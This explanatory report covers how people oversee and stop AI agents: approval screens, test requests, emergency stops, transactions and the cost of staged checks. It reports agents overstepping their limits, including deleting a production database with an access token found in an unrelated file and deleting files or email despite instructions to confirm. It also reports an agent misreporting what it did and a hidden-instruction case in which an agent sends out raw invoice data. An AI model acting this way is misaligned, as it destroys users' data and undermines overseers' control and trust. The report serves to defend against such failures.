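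Asking users to write such rules themselves may not work. A third group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions. When prompted, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, and overall they blocked only about 40%. The reason is unclear, and Yan recruited part of this group separately instead of assigning everyone at random. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat user-written rules as a strong safeguard.

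Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* They recommend that systems not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired of answering. They also want users to be able to say whether a refusal applies to one action or to the whole approach. Otherwise, if a user refuses to let an agent delete a folder with one command, the agent might reasonably try another.

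### What the reviewer should see

People often can't tell from a command what it will do. In the browser game, the threat players missed most often was an instruction to run a script called "analyze". They approved it 65% of the time, although the log just above the prompt showed that the script would send data to an outside server. 45% of the time, they also refused a routine command that clears a project's build folder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found 31 reports in which an uninformative prompt played a part, for example because it named a script without showing its contents.

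An action's effect can also depend on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is harmless, so a prompt that shows only this step gives the reviewer no reason to refuse.

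Hossain and colleagues tested four screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each participant judged 12 requests, half of them dangerous. The first screen showed a short description of the action, and the second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a full chronological log. The fourth had the same facts as the third but stated the consequence in one sentence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and the agent was about to send it to the auditor. That sentence was linked to the log entries that supported it, and the reviewer had to decide whether the action broke the restriction.

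| Screen | Dangerous requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Restriction and full log added | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the evidence. The further improvement from the log to the stated consequence may be due to chance, since the results are compatible with anything from a 20-point reduction in dangerous approvals to a 4-point increase. Stating the consequence also did not help when the danger depended on several earlier steps, where both screens led to 7 wrong approvals out of 30. One sentence may be too short to explain how those steps create the danger.

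Better screens also made people refuse more safe requests, which matters more when dangerous requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and reviewers behave as they did in the experiment, replacing the simplest screen with the best one would cause about 190 more mistaken refusals for each additional dangerous request caught. If one request in six is dangerous, as among the actions that the classifier flags, it would cause about one.

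Review time is also easier to justify when people check only a few actions. Approving 1,000 actions with the simplest screen would take about four and a half hours. Reviewing only the eight irreversible ones with the best screen would take less than five minutes.

Reviewers need a record of what happened, because an agent's own account can be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people supervise an agent that used a web browser. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the browser showed only two. Hossain and colleagues' screen avoids this problem by using a separate monitor that records each tool call and traces where every file came from. In a separate test, the monitor correctly flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported too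 little evidence to judge the other six. Hossain and colleagues recommend showing reviewers where evidence is missing instead of treating those cases as safe.

A clear summary can also reassure people too much. In another study with 12 people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

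A passing test can have the same effect. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the faulty programs they handed over, even though the instructions warned that the automatic checks covered only basic functionality. Asking reviewers how sure they are is therefore of little use. Time spent was a better indicator, as participants averaged 10.8 minutes when they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 when they did not. A review screen could encourage closer checking by stating what the tests did not cover and suggesting a case to try.

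### Test requests

Another way to keep reviewers alert is to add harmless test cases, so that apparent dangers are less rare. Many countries require airports to use a system that inserts images of weapons and explosives into X-rays of real bags, then shows the screener a message that the threat was artificial. The system is mainly meant to train screeners and monitor their performance.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether such cases also help people find real targets. Students searched for a letter T among similar shapes, with a T in 10% of the displays. They found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed 50 test displays into 250 real ones and pointed out the target after each test. False alarms were below 2.2%. The students also searched slightly longer before deciding there was no target, about 3.0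 seconds instead of 2.8.

Many other remedies have failed, including filming searchers and showing them which parts of the display they had not looked at. Becker and colleagues found that test cases helped mainly with targets similar to those in the tests. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that an earlier version of the method, which used short bursts of frequent targets, also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that breast screening with inserted test cases was no more sensitive than having a second person read the images.

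For an agent, a test request could be a dangerous command that the system would never run, much like those in Anthropic's experiment. The tests would have to include each kind of danger that matters, because practice at spotting a command that deletes a database may not help someone notice one that leaks a customer list. At Becker and colleagues' ratio, the tests would add a fifth to the number of requests, which is a small burden for someone who reviews eight actions a day but a large one for someone who reviews hundreds.

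## Whether a stop arrives in time and what it leaves behind

A reviewer or monitor can recognise a fault and still be too slow to prevent most of the damage. If the agent keeps working while someone reacts, the delay adds this much exposure:

action rate × (time to notice + time to stop)

An agent waiting at a checkpoint takes no actions, so a slow reviewer adds no exposure. Delay matters when a fault appears in the middle of a stage, and it matters most when the whole plan runs as a single batch.

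### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a working project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, and nobody has independently confirmed the loss. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the fullest account.

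The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new one to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The new script followed the links and deleted the live project's files.

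The script logged 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 were from the old mirror. If it ran at a steady pace, it deleted about 468 live files a second. A person who needed 30 seconds to notice and stop it would have lost about 14,000 files. To keep the loss below 100, they would have had to stop it within about a fifth of a second.

The agent warned the developer that it had broken something, but only after the script had finished. A model usually receives a script's output only when the script ends, so it can notice a problem as late as a person would.

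Limits set in advance can act much faster. If the script had been limited to ten deletions a second, it would have deleted at most 300 live files during a 30-second delay, although clearing the old mirror would have taken 12 minutes instead of about 14 seconds. A cap of 8,000 deletions would have allowed the intended job to finish and saved at least 40,000 of the live files. Someone would have had to count the mirror's own files, without following the links, to choose that cap.

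The deletions also damaged the folder where Git, a program that records a project's history, keeps earlier versions, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, most of the agent's other tasks on the project had gone well, but those successes were little evidence about a script the agent had just written.

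### A database deleted by one command

On 24 April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost the live production database that its customers depend on. Its founder, Crane, describes the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume, and used an access token it found in an unrelated file to send the request to Railway, the company's hosting provider. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

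A single command did the damage. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), a Railway employee reproduces the request and confirms that Railway's programming interface carried out such requests immediately and offered no way to undo them. Pausing the agent after every action would therefore not have helped. A person could also delete data by mistake with this command. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another customer reports having used it eleven days earlier to delete the wrong one of two volumes.

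A check before the command could have prevented the loss. Crane wants hosting providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot give by itself, such as an approval by text message. Narrower permissions can also prevent such a loss, without needing a person to approve the command. Abdelwahab writes that Railway offered tokens limited to one project and environment, but the token the agent used gave access to the whole account. Crane had created it only to manage web addresses and says nothing warned that it could do more. If the agent had used a token limited to the staging environment, Railway's servers should have refused to delete a production volume.

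A delay before the deletion took effect would also have helped. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, and Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) extended this to deletions requested by programs. The delay gives people two days to stop an otherwise irreversible deletion, but they still have to notice it. PocketOS lost its data on a Friday afternoon, and if nobody had looked until Monday morning, a 48-hour delay would have run out on Sunday.

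The last protection is a backup stored somewhere else, which can prevent permanent loss, although the harm continues until someone restores the data. Crane wrote that the recent backups were in the same volume and disappeared with it, leaving a copy three months old. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable, but Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site. Railway recovered the data two days later, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). In the meantime, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent a day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

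### Cloudflare's outage of 20 February 2026

People have a better chance of stopping a slow task partway. Cloudflare's engineers did so in February 2026, as Tuber and Trumic (2026) describe in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*. The task was ordinary software rather than an AI agent, but an agent's script could easily contain the same mistake.

Some Cloudflare customers own blocks of internet addresses, known as prefixes. Cloudflare announces these to other networks so that traffic for the addresses comes to its machines. Staff used to remove prefixes by hand when customers asked. To automate this, the company wrote a cleanup task that regularly requested a list of prefixes awaiting deletion and deleted them. But the request included the "pending deletion" filter without a value, so the server returned a list of every customer prefix. The task started deleting them all, along with the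 settings that connected them to Cloudflare's services.

It withdrew about 1,100 prefixes in 50 minutes, or 22 a minute. The last column of the table assumes a steady pace.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Prefixes withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| 17:56 | The task starts deleting | 0 |
| 18:13 | Staff begin to investigate failures | about 370 |
| 18:21 | Cloudflare alerts the responsible team | about 550 |
| 18:46 | An engineer shuts the task down | about 1,100 |

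About two thirds of the loss happened after staff knew something was wrong, while they were looking for the cause. Even so, stopping the task saved about three quarters of the 4,306 customer prefixes. Deleting them all would have taken more than three hours, compared with under ten seconds at the speed of the script that deleted the developer's files.

Cloudflare plans to add a circuit breaker, a program that blocks changes when they come too fast or affect too much, without having to find the cause first. A limit of 50 withdrawals an hour, for example, would have stopped the task after a little over two minutes.

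Restoration took much longer than the deletions. Most customers had lost only the announcement of their prefixes and could switch it back on themselves. Around 800 prefixes were back by about 20:20. Roughly 300 others had also lost their service settings, and engineers had to send a new configuration to every machine on the network. They finished at 23:03, more than four hours after the task stopped. (The company gives the outage's total length as 6 hours and 7 minutes, but its own timeline adds up to an hour less.)

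### Why the stop has to work from outside the agent

Cloudflare's engineer could end the task directly, but telling an AI agent to stop is less reliable. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, wrote that an agent had started deleting her email although she had told it to confirm before acting. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program running on a Mac mini in her home or office. Goldman (2026) reports in the Fortune article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent had worked well in a test inbox for weeks.

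Yue believes the agent lost her instruction because the real inbox was much larger, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. When a conversation becomes too long for a model, the software can replace the earlier parts with a summary, which is called compaction. The summary may leave out an instruction that restricted what the agent could do.

Yue wrote, "I couldn't stop it from my phone," in a post quoted in Ahmed's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026). She had to run to the computer. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she had repeatedly ordered the agent to stop and finally ended it on the Mac mini. All these reports rest on Yue's own posts, and they differ on the damage. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the database entry says only that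 it attempted to delete emails.

OpenClaw may have had a working stop command. 3DTested's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* reports that readers told Yue the program has a built-in response to a plain "stop" message. But an emergency stop is of limited use if someone in a panic has to type the exact words that trigger it.

An instruction to an agent is text that the model may lose, misread or ignore as it continues the task. PocketOS had also given its agent written rules against destructive commands, but Crane later called those rules "advisory, not enforcing". A stop from outside ends the agent's program, withdraws its access or blocks its requests, so it works whatever text the model produces.

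Limits on the length of a run have to come from outside as well. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for loops in agent software that could repeat without a firm limit. In one project, the program called the model again each time it requested another web search. The loop would end if the model stopped asking, but nothing forced it to. A limit can also be in the wrong place. If a tool is limited to five retries per request, the agent can still call that tool a thousand times.

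Hou and colleagues confirmed 68 such faults in 47 of the 6,549 projects they examined, or less than 1% of the projects. Their method finds only loops that are visible in the code, so the true number could be higher.

Stopping the agent may not stop the work it has started. A script may keep running after the model that launched it has stopped, and a remote service may complete a request it has accepted. Closing Cursor one second after it sent the deletion request would probably not have saved PocketOS's database. The owner therefore needs a way to stop the actions where they take effect, for example by suspending the agent's database account. Testing the stop on a harmless job shows whether it works and how many seconds to put into the formula.

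### What a halt leaves behind

Stopping an agent partway can leave data half changed. If someone stops the telephone-number job after 5,000 records, half the list is in the new format and half in the old, and the company's dialling software may handle only one format. An agent stopped while issuing refunds may have sent a payment but not yet marked the order as refunded. Whoever resumes the job from the order records would then pay that customer twice.

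Other programs may keep using the half-changed data. *Claude Code ate my repo*, by spikelab, describes a project in which small programs ran automatically after certain events. Git's index, the list of files that belong in the next saved version, had been lost. When the agent edited a file, one program created a new index that contained only that file. Another then saved a version from the new index, and Git recorded 875 missing files as deleted. Both programs worked as their owner intended, but neither checked whether the index was intact.

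A halted program can also leave behind a lock, which is a marker that stops two programs from changing the same data at once. If someone ends a program before it has removed its lock, other programs may wait or fail to run until a person clears the lock. A restart may then fail for a reason unrelated to the original fault.

Messages are harder to deal with because nobody can reverse their effect on the recipients. If an agent has told 3,000 of 10,000 customers the wrong figure for a price rise, stopping it protects the other 7,000. The first 3,000 still need a correction, and some may already have cancelled.

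Blocking a single action can cause similar trouble in a chain of dependent steps. If an agent cancels a customer's flight and a monitor then blocks the new booking, the customer is left without a ticket. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent such dead ends by checking the whole plan before the agent uses any tool.

In this system, a model writes the plan as a small program with branches. A verifier then checks that every tool call has valid inputs, that every path follows the company's rules, and that at least one branch is open at each step, whatever the tools return. The verifier would reject one faulty plan, for example, because it cancelled a reservation without first checking whether the customer had already flown. During the run, a monitor checks each call again. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent receives the remaining steps of the plan and looks for another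 route.

On 207 simulated tasks with four models, the system broke no rules and completed 1.7 times as many tasks, on average, as the best alternative. However, people had to check the formal version of the company's rules clause by clause before the tests. A plan can also follow every written rule and do something the customer did not want. If a block leaves no other branch available, the agent has to improvise.

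### Dry runs and pause points

A dry run lists what a program would do without doing it. For Cloudflare's cleanup task, a list of all 4,306 prefixes would have made the fault obvious. For the developer's mirror, a simple list might have looked harmless, because files reached through a junction can appear under the mirror's own folder name. A better dry run would have printed each file's real location.

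The rehearsal also has to resemble the real run. Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would take, but not a task that deleted prefixes on its own, and its test data were not realistic enough to reveal the error. A list made in the rehearsal can become outdated if the data change before the real run. The rehearsal can also do damage if the program fails to hold back the real action. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports one such case. Testing a deletion script is safer from an account that has no permission to delete anything valuable.

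A safe pause point is a moment when the data are consistent and no step is half finished. In the refund job, that moment comes after the agent has paid a customer, updated the order and sent the confirmation. Stopping there avoids double payments but takes longer, because the agent first has to reach the pause point. If each refund takes four actions, the agent takes at most three more before it stops. If the only pause point comes after all 2,000 refunds, the stop doesn't prevent any of them.

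Putting irreversible steps last makes more of the plan safe to interrupt. An agent can calculate all its refunds and let someone check them before it sends the first payment. In the mirror case, the agent could have renamed the old copy, built and tested the new one, and then deleted the old one. Renaming the old copy would not have affected the files its links pointed to. Deleting it would still have required a safe script, but the developer could have waited until there was a backup.

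Some plans don't allow this order. A hotel may require payment before it confirms a room, and the rest of the trip may depend on that confirmation. The order of the planned steps also doesn't protect against an action that was never in the plan, such as the deletion at PocketOS.

### Transactions and rollback

Databases offer a stronger protection called a transaction, a group of changes that take effect all at once or not at all. The changes become final only when the program commits them. If someone halts the program before then, the database discards the changes and releases its locks.

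Putting all 10,000 customer records in one transaction would make any halt during the job harmless to the data. But at ten records a second, it could lock records for up to 17 minutes, even if other staff needed them. With 100 records per transaction, each lock would last about ten seconds at most, and a halt would leave only complete groups of 100. The halt would not undo the groups already finished, so the checks between stages would still matter.

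A transaction ensures that a set of changes is made completely or not at all, but it doesn't ensure that the changes are correct. If the script drops telephone extensions, the database will commit the damaged numbers like any others. Transactions also usually cover only one database, so they cannot take back an email or a bank payment that the agent has sent. Railway offers something similar to a transaction for changes to a customer's servers. According to Abdelwahab, users can collect changes, compare them with the current setup and discard any of them before they take effect. The request that deleted PocketOS's database bypassed this step.

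After a commit, the owner needs a backup or another record of the old values. Railway can restore some databases to any moment in roughly the past four weeks if the customer has switched this feature on. Restoring the whole database also removes good changes, such as orders staff have taken since the agent began its work. It is often better to restore the old data into a separate copy and use it to replace only the damaged records.

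### Compensating and repeating actions

When an agent can't roll back an action, it can take a compensating action, a new one that offsets the first, such as refunding a mistaken charge, cancelling a booking or sending a correction. Some harm often remains, such as a cancellation fee or a customer who has read two contradictory emails. Compensating actions should usually run in the reverse order of the original steps, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If an agent has created a customer account and then placed an order on it, it should cancel the order before closing the account.

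An attempt to undo an error can do more damage than the error. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that an agent trying to undo a mistake deleted a user's home directory, which it had mistaken for a temporary backup. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), described a related problem found in a handful of reports about GPT-5.6, in which the model tried to redefine the home directory as a temporary one and then deleted the real one by mistake. This happened most often when users had turned off both the sandbox and automatic review.

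These reports cannot show how often repairs go wrong, because successful repairs rarely make the news. But a repair by the same agent deserves at least as much checking as the original action. An agent that confused two folders may confuse them again when it cleans up. A halt should therefore also prevent the agent from starting repairs on its own.

Resuming a halted job is easier if its actions are idempotent, meaning that doing one twice has the same effect as doing it once. "Set this customer's credit to $50" is idempotent, but "add $50 to this customer's credit" is not. If restarted, a script that puts a country code in front of every telephone number would add a second code to the numbers it had already changed, so it should first check whether the code is there.

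An agent can make a payment repeatable by giving it a unique reference, so that the bank or payment company ignores a second request with the same reference. This works only if the agent reuses the old reference after a restart, so it must save the reference before it sends the payment. Repeatability doesn't correct a wrong action. A repeatable command that sets every customer's credit to $500 instead of $50 will do so again after each restart.

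### When finishing is safer than stopping

Sometimes the half-finished state is worse than either the old state or the new one. Suppose an agent changes a database password and then has to update the five programs that use it. If a monitor halts the agent right after the password change, none of the five programs can reach the database. Entering the new password in all five is probably safer than waiting an hour for a reviewer. It is often safer to finish a restoration from backup that is already under way, too.

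For a repeated action, the choice depends on how much work remains. Let *R* be the number of remaining actions, *p* the share that would do damage, *D* the harm from each damaged target and *H* the harm from leaving the job half done. Finishing is better than stopping if

*R* × *p* × *D* < *H*

Suppose that the telephone-number script damages 2% of the records it changes, each damaged record costs $20, and stopping partway would leave the list in two formats, which would disrupt the company's calls and cost $500. If 500 records remain, finishing would do about $200 of damage, so finishing is cheaper than stopping. If 9,000 remain, finishing would do about $3,600 of damage, so the job should stop. The two options cost the same when 1,250 records remain. If someone can restore the whole list from a backup within a minute, that is better than either option.

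The calculation requires a good estimate of *p*, which people often lack when an alarm sounds. At 18:13, Cloudflare's staff did not yet know which program was withdrawing the prefixes or what it would do next. Finishing is reasonable when people understand the fault and know that the remaining steps are sound. Otherwise, stopping is usually safer, because they can resume a halted job later but may be unable to reverse further actions.

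The owner should decide before the run whether a halt takes effect immediately or at the next safe pause point, because people under pressure are unlikely to make that choice well in the few seconds available. The plan can specify the choice for each stage. In the password example, the agent would treat all six changes as one unit and pause only before or after it. An emergency stop should still be able to interrupt that unit, in case the agent starts doing something else.

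## What staging costs in time, and when it is worth it

A checkpoint takes time in every run but prevents damage only in runs that go wrong. In a plan of dependent steps, the pauses can save at least as much time as they take, because the agent has less work to redo after an error. Zhou and colleagues found a 13.54% time saving in runs of this kind. When a plan repeats the same action, pausing doesn't save any time in a run without errors. Three five-minute checks would nearly double the 17-minute job of correcting 10,000 customer records.

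### What a pause costs

The reviewer's own time is the easiest cost to calculate. At $60 an hour, a five-minute check costs $5.

Waiting for the reviewer often takes longer than the review. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a paper on agents in finance, gives a simple model of the delay but no measurements. If the agent needs time *L* for each case, and a share *q* of cases also waits a time *W* for a person, the average case takes *L* + *qW*. Suppose the agent needs two minutes, a person takes four hours to respond, and one case in ten goes to a person. The average case then takes 26 minutes. Doubling the agent's speed would save one minute per case on average, while sending half as many cases to a person would save twelve.

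Pauses can also require extra model calls, which can cost more than the work itself if a language model does the checking. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured several of these checking methods, including debates between models. A single check multiplied the time by up to 28.9 and the cost by up to 53.2. The more expensive methods were not always more accurate, and some checks made the results worse.

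Staging also reduces the time saved by working in parallel. Ten copies of a script could correct the 10,000 records in 100 seconds, but three five-minute checks would make the job take ten times as long. People who run several agents at once can lose time this way too. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who runs three or four Claude Code sessions at once. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes. If it had asked for permission at 10:05, it might have waited all night.

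The harm from finishing late varies most. In the survey behind *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 66% of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond. Only 5 of the 20 cases the researchers examined in interviews needed an immediate response, including voice agents. Most of the others worked in the background on tasks that take people far longer.

In *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, Fareed (2026) converts delay into money at a fixed rate per second. If an analyst who earns $100 an hour can't work until the job finishes, each second of delay costs about 2.8 cents, and fifteen minutes cost $25. If nobody needs the result before tomorrow, the delay costs nothing.

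### What batching saves

The best measurements of batching come from programmatic tool calling, in which an agent writes one program that makes many tool calls. Without it, the model must run again after each call or group of calls, and every result goes into its context. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, gives the example of finding which of 20 employees overspent their travel budgets. Separate calls would put more than 2,000 expense items in the model's context. A program can add them up and return only the two or three names.

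On complex research tasks, calling tools from a program reduced average token use by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. A program that makes 20 calls also avoids at least 19 runs of the model, each taking a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points on one test and five on another. Anthropic later applied the technique to web search, where programs filter pages before the model reads them. According to Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering*, performance improved by 11% with 24% fewer input tokens.

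*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 14 models. When each call depended on the one before, 13 models were faster with a single program, typically taking about half the time. GPT-5 took 2.8 times as long with a program because it reasoned at length before writing it. Programs used more tokens for small jobs and fewer for jobs with more than about 26 calls. They also left out fewer calls. When a task needed 100 calls at once, Claude Sonnet 5 always made all of them with a program, but never when it listed them individually.

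These savings are real, but they are weak evidence about batches of risky actions. Research and web search mostly read data, and a mistaken search damages nothing. Patel and colleagues used tools that only returned their inputs, so no call could do harm or produce a surprising result. Anthropic recommends the method for operations that can run in parallel or are safe to retry.

Much of the saving also doesn't require giving up checks. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of office tasks, found that programs greatly reduced input tokens even though agents combined few calls. This is probably because the programs kept intermediate results out of the model's context, which a program that pauses between stages can also do.

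*I-PTC* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested programs with pauses by giving agents 240 simulated tasks, such as scheduling and shopping. Tasks in the main set needed about 88 tool calls on average. In the standard version, each program's data is lost when it ends, so the next program starts afresh. In the interactive version, the agent runs a piece of code, inspects the result and continues with all its data intact. The table shows the average time per task.

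| Model | Separate calls | Standard programs | Interactive programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14 s | 19 s | 16 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 118 s | 45 s | 54 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85 s | 97 s | 66 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | 240 s | 180 s | 147 s |

The interactive version was faster than the standard one for three of the four models. With GPT-5.4 mini, a few standard programs wasted a lot of time on brute-force calculations that the agent chose before it had any results. The interactive version raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 71.5% to 80.0%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 83.9% to 80.6%.

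The pauses do not explain all of this, because the interactive version also had a better way of looking up how tools work. In separate tests on two models, keeping the data between pieces raised success rates by 0.6 to 5.7 percentage points, and some of these gains may be due to chance. Still, stopping to look at intermediate results did not generally slow the agents down. The model checked the results itself, so no time was spent waiting for a person.

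### The 25% increase in code changes

Anthropic reports that among business customers who adopted Claude Code's auto mode, its users ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code project. Auto mode may have caused some of this increase, but the figure doesn't control for other differences. Auto mode was optional for these customers, and people who write a lot of code have the most to gain from fewer prompts. They may also have adopted newer models or taken on different projects around the same time. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure their size or quality.

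Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as under the old default. How much this affects output depends on how long each interruption lasts. Suppose an agent used to work for one minute between prompts and now works for nine. If the user answers each prompt in ten seconds, output per hour rises by about 15%. If the user is away and takes five minutes to answer, output nearly quadruples.

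Auto mode replaces most human approvals with an automatic check before the action, so the comparison is between two ways of checking. Even if auto mode caused the whole 25% increase, that would not support running without checks.

### Three schedules for 10,000 records

Suppose the fault that damages 2% of the customer records is present. The table compares a single batch with two staged plans, for checks of different quality. A check "notices" the fault if it halts the run when there is any damage to find. The times are for a run with no fault, and assume five minutes per check and no wait for the reviewer.

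| Plan | Time | Damage if checks always notice | Damage if they notice 89% of the time | Damage if they notice 13.6% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single batch | 17 minutes | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 260 records, then the rest | 22 minutes | 6 | 28 | 174 |
| 10, 100, 1,000, then 8,890 | 32 minutes | 4 | 9 | 151 |

The two imperfect rates come from Claude Code's classifier and Anthropic's human testers. They were measured on a different task, judging dangerous commands, so they are only illustrations here. A program that compares old and new telephone numbers might notice nearly every fault, while a person skimming a long list might notice very few.

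If the checks are perfect, one check prevents almost as much damage as three. But 260 records is close to the best place for a single check only when the fault affects 2% of records. If the fault affects 20%, the plan with one check damages 52 records and the plan with three damages about 4. Extra checks also help when each check may miss the damage, since a later one can still catch it.

This second chance exists only if the misses are independent. A reviewer who doesn't know that extensions matter will miss the fault at all three checks. Suppose that 89% of reviewers would always notice the damage and 11% never would. With the same reviewer at every check, the average damage in the three-check plan is about 26 records instead of 9. So it is better to use different kinds of check, such as comparing the numbers after one stage and making a few test calls after the next.

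### The break-even chance of a fault

Staging is worth its cost if the damage it prevents, on average over all runs, exceeds the cost of the checks. Let *π* be the chance that the method is faulty, *S* the number of records that staging saves if it is, and *D* the harm from each damaged record. The average benefit is *πSD*. If the plan has *n* checks and each costs *C*, they cost *nC*. (This slightly overstates the cost, because a faulty run often halts before the last check.) The two are equal when

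*π* = *nC* / (*SD*)

With perfect checks, the three-check plan saves about 196 records when the method has the fault. If a check costs $5 and a damaged record $20, the plan spends $15 on checks to avoid about $3,920 in damage. It is therefore worthwhile if more than about 0.4% of methods (one in 260) have the fault. The table shows how this result changes with the harm and the quality of the checks.

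| Harm per damaged record | Checks always notice | Notice 89% of the time | Notice 13.6% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| $1 | 8% | 8% | 31% |

When the harm is large, even poor checks are worth having. But they don't prevent most of the damage, so improving them would help much more than adding more of them.

The cost of a check should include any delay that matters. If the analyst who earns $100 an hour is idle during the fifteen minutes of checking, the total cost rises from $15 to $40, and the break-even chance with perfect checks rises to 1%. If each check also waits an hour for a reviewer, the total is $340 and the break-even chance is almost 9%. False halts also add to the cost. If each of the three checks wrongly stopped 1% of sound runs, and each false halt wasted $100 of someone's time, the total would rise by about $3.

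The same calculation can show whether a single check is worthwhile. Without the pause after the first 10 records, the 2% fault would damage only 0.4 more records on average, a loss of about $7. The pause costs $5, so it would be worthwhile for this fault alone only if about two in three methods had it. The pause is mainly meant to catch a fault that ruins every record. Without it, such a fault would damage 110 records instead of 10 before the next check. Catching the fault early therefore saves $2,000, which makes the pause worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above 1 in 400.

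### Automatic checks, with people on call

The most effective way to reduce waiting is to have a program check each stage and call a person only when a check raises an alarm. If each automatic comparison of the records costs two cents, three cost six cents. At $20 a record, the comparisons are worthwhile even if only one method in 65,000 has the fault.

Before auto mode existed, the engineer at Nuro built a similar system for single actions. A small model approved the routine 90%, and a person received the sensitive ones as chat messages. At Gusto, a business software company, about 90% of Claude Code sessions in auto mode ran without a blocked action, according to Vorwerck.

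When a program checks the stages instead of a person, a fault it cannot detect passes every stage unnoticed. An owner can reduce this risk by having someone inspect a random sample of the stages that passed. Alarms can also come when nobody is available. If a false alarm halts an overnight job at 11 p.m., the rest of the night is lost unless the agent has other work that doesn't depend on a person's answer.

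### Preparing the next stage during the review

An agent can also keep working while it waits, as long as nothing it does takes effect. While a reviewer spends five minutes on the first ten records, the agent can calculate corrections for the next 3,000 and store them in a separate table. If the reviewer approves, a program copies in the corrections for the next stage. If the reviewer finds a fault, the agent discards the table. The three-check job would then take under 20 minutes instead of 32, if copying is quick.

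When one step finishes, Ro and colleagues' system starts the next steps at once and checks the finished step's output in the background. If the check changes the output substantially, the system discards the steps that depended on it and runs them again. Compared with waiting for each check, this reduced the average time to a fully checked result by 22%, 31% and 49% on three sets of problems.

The price is wasted work after a failed check. On average, this equals the chance of failure multiplied by the cost of the steps that ran ahead. In Fareed's simplest rule, running ahead is worthwhile if

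*P* × (value of the time saved) > (1 − *P*) × (cost of the wasted work)

where *P* is the chance that the agent can use the early work. If preparing the next stage costs 50 cents in model calls and would save an analyst five idle minutes, worth $8.33, it is worthwhile whenever *P* is above about 6%.

This rule applies only when the early work can be safely thrown away. Fareed allows an operation to run ahead if it has no side effects, if repeating it with the right input would overwrite the mistake, or if the system holds back its effect until the check has passed. An operation that sends an email or charges a card as soon as it starts must wait, however likely it is to be right. Overwriting is the least safe of the three, since another program might use the wrong value before the agent corrects it.

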